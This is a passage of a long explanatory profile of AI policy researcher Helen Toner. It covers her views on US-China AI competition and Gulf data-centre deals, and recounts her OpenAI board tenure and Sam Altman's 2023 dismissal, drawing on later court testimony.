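Even if self-improving AI were a finish line, the US and China would be in a race only if both were trying to reach it. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, argued in separate articles that the US was wrong to fixate on AGI while China sensibly put AI to work. Two of CSET's senior China researchers, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, replied that China was pursuing both AGI and practical uses of AI. As Toner summarised their case, Beijing's "AI Plus" plan integrates AI into sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare, while the government continues to promote AGI.

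This is hard to settle because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or the more modest idea of general-purpose AI, so a plan that seems to promise AGI may mean only general-purpose AI. Chinese sources sometimes write "AGI" in English letters or refer to superintelligence, which is clearer evidence. The Trump administration has since created a similar problem in English by calling all AI "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that the Chinese government calls simply an AI dialogue.

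Toner agreed with her colleagues that China was pursuing both aims. She was less sure that its leaders were "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming soon and will matter enormously. The newsletter ChinaTalk had published an imagined debate on the subject between a believer and a sceptic, and she sided with the sceptic. DeepSeek's staff clearly believed in AGI, but she saw no sign that China's leaders were pursuing it as hard as the top American companies were. The US government did not seem very AGI-pilled to her either. So in 2025 the people most likely to think they were in a race worked for companies.

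None of this contradicts Hannas and Chang, because a government can fund AGI research without putting all its resources into it. But China's emphasis on applications may not be entirely a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the different kinds of progress Chinese developers pursue partly to government policy and partly to constraints on the industry. If those constraints eased, Beijing's priorities might change.

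### Surveillance in Xinjiang, supercomputers in the Gulf

In 2019 many people in Washington feared that China's methods of control, and the surveillance systems its companies sold abroad, threatened the US. Toner had not heard a convincing version of this argument. She thought Western coverage had exaggerated the social credit system, a group of schemes for rating how trustworthy people and companies are. Beijing's plans for it worried her, but the schemes were still prototypes and a fairly small part of how the state controlled people. The wider surveillance, the camps in Xinjiang and the censorship of private chats troubled her much more. The app WeChat, for example, might fail to deliver a message without telling the sender. She suggested that the US respond to all this as a matter of human rights, because she was not sure it endangered American security.

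Six years later, she was warning about autocracies having American computers, after the US provisionally approved large data centres with Nvidia chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. She understood the attraction, since the Gulf has land and energy, while the US has chips but also slow building permits and a strained electricity grid. She saw few drawbacks if such a site was fully under American control, like an American military base.

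She worried more about deals that gave the host government a larger share of the chips. Gulf states have close ties to China, including joint military exercises, and those ties might help Beijing gain access to the chips. They are also autocracies. The UAE bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents, and Toner recalled that it scored about 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of political freedom. AI companies say that computing power will largely determine national power. If they are right, she argued, these deals could give a lot of power to royal families whose priority is to stay in charge. OpenAI presented its UAE project as a victory for democracy, which she said "certainly looks cynical to me". She also dismissed the companies' warning that China would make the same offer if the US refused, saying that China could not produce nearly enough chips.

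This mostly reflects a different question rather than a change of mind. In 2019 she was asking whether a foreign government's repression of its own people put the US at risk. In 2025 she was asking whether the US should supply such a government with one of the world's largest computing clusters, and someone can consistently answer no to both. But one of her premises has shifted. In 2019 she discussed authoritarian governments' AI as a tool for controlling their populations. By 2025 she was taking seriously the idea that computing power alone could make a country strong. If it does, an autocracy's AI matters to American security even when the autocracy is friendly.

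In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This restriction could reduce the risk of helping China, but it does not address the power of the host governments.

### From "barely talking" to an emergency channel

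When Wiblin asked in 2025 why nobody was negotiating with China over advanced AI, Toner said the two governments were "barely talking at all". Officials did not agree on whether AGI was possible, close or dangerous, so there was little basis for negotiating over AI. Talks on other subjects kept collapsing, and she recalled a period with almost none after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The US usually wanted talks more than China did, and she thought Beijing exploited this by demanding something in return for resuming them.

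American diplomats also doubted that talking to China achieved much. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that China would stop stealing American companies' trade secrets, but Toner said the consensus was that the theft resumed within months. The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, didn't go terribly, but they didn't go well either. The US sent some of its best AI policy people, while China sent people who specialized in handling Americans and knew almost nothing about AI. Toner suspected that China agrees to such meetings partly to look like a great power.

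Trump and Xi began meeting often in 2026. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the Washington summit, economic officials discussed early warnings about AI threats at meetings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House then announced a formal dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Beijing confirmed both the following day.

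These commitments are to talk, and they don't limit what anyone may build. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place or whether the channel is working.

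In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would be the most substantial agreement so far, but its scope is uncertain because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of major operations.

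He also insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) similarly argues that the two countries have plenty to discuss even though neither is ready to slow down. This fits Toner's distinction between a competition and a race. Rivals who expect to coexist for decades have good reason to share warnings about accidents, while a government that expected to win outright within a year or two would have less reason to reveal that its own systems had gone wrong.

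Toner's description of the two governments was fair in September 2025 but is now out of date. She does not seem to have commented publicly on the new dialogue, but the problems she described still help in judging it. If China again sends diplomats who know little about AI, the exchange on testing will achieve about as much as the Geneva talks did. The military promise depends on trust, as the 2015 agreement on trade secrets did, and would be at least as hard to check.

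The talks could also become a bargaining chip again. Economic officials prepared the AI agreement alongside their trade negotiations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and a changed political mood in Washington as threats to the whole relationship. In 2019 Toner complained that mixing trade with security made American warnings less credible. That mixing now means a tariff dispute could close the channel for reporting an AI accident.

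## What did her time on OpenAI's board do to her 2019 views on companies and influence?

In 2019 Toner thought the people building AI could exercise some of the restraint themselves. OpenAI had released only a much smaller version of GPT-2 in case people misused the full one. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Toner applauded the company for starting a conversation about when research should stay private, and she did not want government to lead that conversation.

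Wiblin also asked her whether anyone could influence government in a predictable way. Toner agreed that it made little sense to draw up grand plans with many steps, but said a person could make slight adjustments often, or take a position in which an important situation might come up. She cited Robert Caro's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Bobby Kennedy influenced the decisions because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room did. She warned that the important situation will probably never come, and that you may look back and feel you accomplished little, but she faced such a situation herself four years later at OpenAI.

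### A company under a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. According to a court filing quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Microsoft invested $1 billion that year for returns capped at 2,000%. Profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

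OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can vote them out, but OpenAI's directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and their primary legal duty was to the mission. On paper, they could dismiss a chief executive even if he was making investors rich.

Toner joined the board in September 2021. The role was unpaid and part-time, and she kept her job at CSET. She and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in 2018, later wrote that they had been "cautiously optimistic" at the start. They thought OpenAI's way of governing itself might become a blueprint for other AI developers.

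After three directors left in 2023, six remained on the board. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The six could not agree on new members. Toner said in a deposition that the board was considering AI safety specialists, while Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. She also accepted a lawyer's suggestion that he had stalled.

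### The paper that praised a rival

In October 2023 Toner and two CSET colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their statements about AI believable. They drew on the idea of a costly signal, an action that would hurt someone who did not mean it. Any company can say it cares about safety, but holding back a finished product is more convincing because the company loses sales and attention.

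Toner and her colleagues compared OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. OpenAI had published a detailed account of the risks of its GPT-4 model, but they argued that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed this by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic had delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar, and they treated that delay as a costly signal. Toner had applauded much the same kind of restraint in 2019, but now she was comparing OpenAI unfavourably with another company.

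That November, The New York Times reported that Altman had told colleagues the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. Sutskever later testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her from the board. Directors do not usually praise a competitor in print, and she might have left that case study to her co-authors. But her duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its reputation, and she had no reason under that mission to pretend that OpenAI's safety record was the best in the industry.

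Altman then did more damage to his relations with the board when, according to McCauley's deposition, he falsely told another director that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave.

### Five days in November

Toner said in a deposition heard in court that by then Sutskever had contacted her with serious concerns about Altman's honesty (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until enough of Altman's allies left the board. When the three outside directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", using email that disappears after it is read. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

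On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field (2026) reconstructs the days that followed in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. On Friday the board announced the decision and said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

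The announcement gave no examples, and neither the staff nor Microsoft had time to prepare for it. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would go against its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of her legal duty, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and had no duty to preserve the company for its own sake. But giving that answer to people who were about to lose their employer helped Altman's side.

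On Sunday the directors discussed bringing Altman back, then chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and every OpenAI employee. More than 750 of them, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and by Monday morning Sutskever had signed too. He later said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" otherwise.

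The staff had money at stake as well as loyalty. According to Heath, while Microsoft was discussing the mass hiring, an OpenAI executive estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Late on Tuesday 21 November, Altman and the board reached a deal for his return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

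The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make employees stay and work for his successor. OpenAI's structure protected the directors from shareholders' votes, but Microsoft could still put pressure on them by offering jobs to the whole workforce.

### The charges and the review

For six months, Toner said little in public about why the board had fired Altman. In May 2024 she told the podcast The TED AI Show that he had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. After the October paper, she said, he had lied to other directors to try to push her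 out.

Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and referred to a review the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI had published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After interviewing dozens of people, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not foreseen the upheaval.

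Taylor stressed another finding, that the decision had not arisen from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. This does not contradict Toner's complaint that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety checks. Someone can believe that without thinking any particular product is dangerous. OpenAI never published the full report. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the affair.

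### Under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Most of the people involved in the firing testified under oath in the case, in depositions in 2025 and at a trial in April and May 2026. Their testimony gives a much more specific account than the board gave at the time.

A lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision. Altman had not told the board that ChatGPT was about to come out, or that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with Microsoft. He had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that the company's lawyers thought a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need its review. The other two incidents were the stalled search for a safety expert and the false report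 of McCauley's opinion of Toner.

Toner described a wider effort to weaken the board. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo step down because Quora sold access to other companies' AI models. The directors had already agreed that only developing a competing model would disqualify someone, which Quora was not doing. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to ask more questions. Altman also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman he expected to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and he dropped the idea.

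The startup fund came up by chance when other investors asked D'Angelo about it at a dinner. He emailed the board, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. This mattered because Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company has said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

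Toner testified that the news about ChatGPT had not surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". The remark supports her description of Altman, but it also reflects badly on the board. ChatGPT came out almost a year before the directors acted, and they could have demanded more information much earlier.

The weakest part of their case was how they checked the evidence. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people the memo named, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He said the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. Murati stood by her criticisms. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and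 completely the opposite to another". But she called her complaints purely managerial, and thought nobody could trust the process the board had used to fire him.

Witnesses also disagreed about a proposed merger with Anthropic. Over the weekend of the crisis, OpenAI's directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a deal in which those leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever said that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more open to it and that Toner was the most supportive. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied online that she had not arranged the call and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* reports that she did testify that making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

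The merger talks looked bad for Toner because they came a month after her paper praised Anthropic, but they don't explain the firing well. The complaints that led to it came from Sutskever and Murati, and Sutskever did not want the merger.

The trial settled none of this. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers quoted Toner when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination. But the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026). Even a ruling on the merits of Musk's complaint would have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity rather than whether Altman deserved to lose his job.

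### Was the board naive?

In their 2025 conversation for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin told Toner that even people who sympathised with the board's aims thought it had acted amateurishly and failed to consider how staff, investors and the public would react. She said she understood why it looked that way, but that the directors had considered nearly everything critics said they should have done and had good reasons for not doing it. They had made hundreds of small decisions over the weekend, and she said "I basically stand behind" the larger ones. She did not expect to convince outsiders, partly because of confidentiality and partly because so much depended on small details about particular people.

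An outsider cannot check most of this, but the testimony does explain why the directors acted in secret, which was their most criticised choice. If they had consulted Microsoft or the senior staff, Altman would probably have found out and organised against them. He did so anyway, and hardly anyone was ready to defend the directors because they had consulted almost nobody.

The directors' reliance on Murati is harder to defend. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had shown no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had helped to cause it. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that "she was the wind". This suggests that the board made Murati chief executive without knowing whether she would support its decision in public. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either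 way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Even if the directors discussed every alternative, at least one of them badly misjudged how employees would react.

Toner also suggested why the board was able to act at all. She was the only member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. Others in and around the company depended on their standing in Silicon Valley, where she thought people tended to treat founders as geniuses whom a board should cheer on. She had colleagues in Washington who valued her work on national security and did not much care what the technology industry thought of her. She believed this contributed to the decision and let her speak about it more freely afterwards. If she is right, a board needs members who can risk making enemies in the industry, whatever powers its charter gives them.

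### After self-governance

Toner has explicitly changed her mind on one point, whether AI companies can govern themselves. In May 2024 she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had been an experiment in self-governance, and that their experience had persuaded them an AI company could not reliably govern itself under the pressure of profit. Fortune (2024) summarised the article as saying that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. Toner and McCauley wanted governments to step in, but warned that badly designed rules could burden smaller companies and protect the largest ones.

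Toner has not described her later position as a reversal of what she said about GPT-2, and the two are compatible. In 2019 she was discussing who should decide whether researchers publish their work, while by 2024 she was discussing who should oversee companies with billions of dollars at stake. She was also already asking a federal agency to write safety standards in 2019. It is reasonable to infer that she would now put less weight on a company's voluntary restraint, but the hope she says she lost dates from 2021 and concerned OpenAI's structure.

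Her proposals since then have been fairly modest. In September 2024 she told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require more transparency from the developers of high-stakes AI, support outside audits and protect whistleblowers. She also asked for clearer liability rules, more research on measuring what AI systems can do and more technical expertise in government. These measures address a problem she faced as a director. The board depended on Altman for its information, and a regulator that has to rely on the companies will be in the same position.

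In 2025 she again called for disclosure and for officials who understand the technology, so that a small group of experts inside the companies would not make all the decisions. She said policymakers often turn to the companies because they can explain what is realistic. She also worried about the opposite danger, that strict rules would leave only a few firms able to compete and concentrate power in their hands. Disclosure appealed to her partly because it is useful whichever danger turns out to be greater. But somebody still has to act on the information, and OpenAI's directors were unable to keep Altman out even though they eventually learned a good deal about him.

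Her favourite example of good policy was SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, caused a furious argument in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then appointed a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53. Toner called the new bill "an astonishing triumph of sensible policymaking over distorted rhetoric", but acknowledged that it was a smaller step with smaller potential benefits. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

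She also wanted public officials to police OpenAI's nonprofit. In 2024 the company proposed to loosen the nonprofit's control of the business, but partly backed down after pressure from campaigners and state attorneys general, who enforce charity law. Toner welcomed this but still doubted the new plan. She wanted the mission to remain the directors' first legal obligation, and worried that Altman and others were negotiating on both sides of the deal. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

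Toner does not seem to have said whether her time on the board changed her view of the two routes to influence. The important situation she had thought unlikely did arise, and she was in a position to act. Altman returned within a week, and she left the board. But the episode gave her a much larger audience for her arguments about regulation, and it showed officials how little a company's own board could do. She has since gone back to making slight adjustments, as the head of a research group that gives policymakers evidence and specific options. She told Wiblin that people on the West Coast often know her only from the board, while in Washington she still meets people who know CSET's work but have never heard her name.
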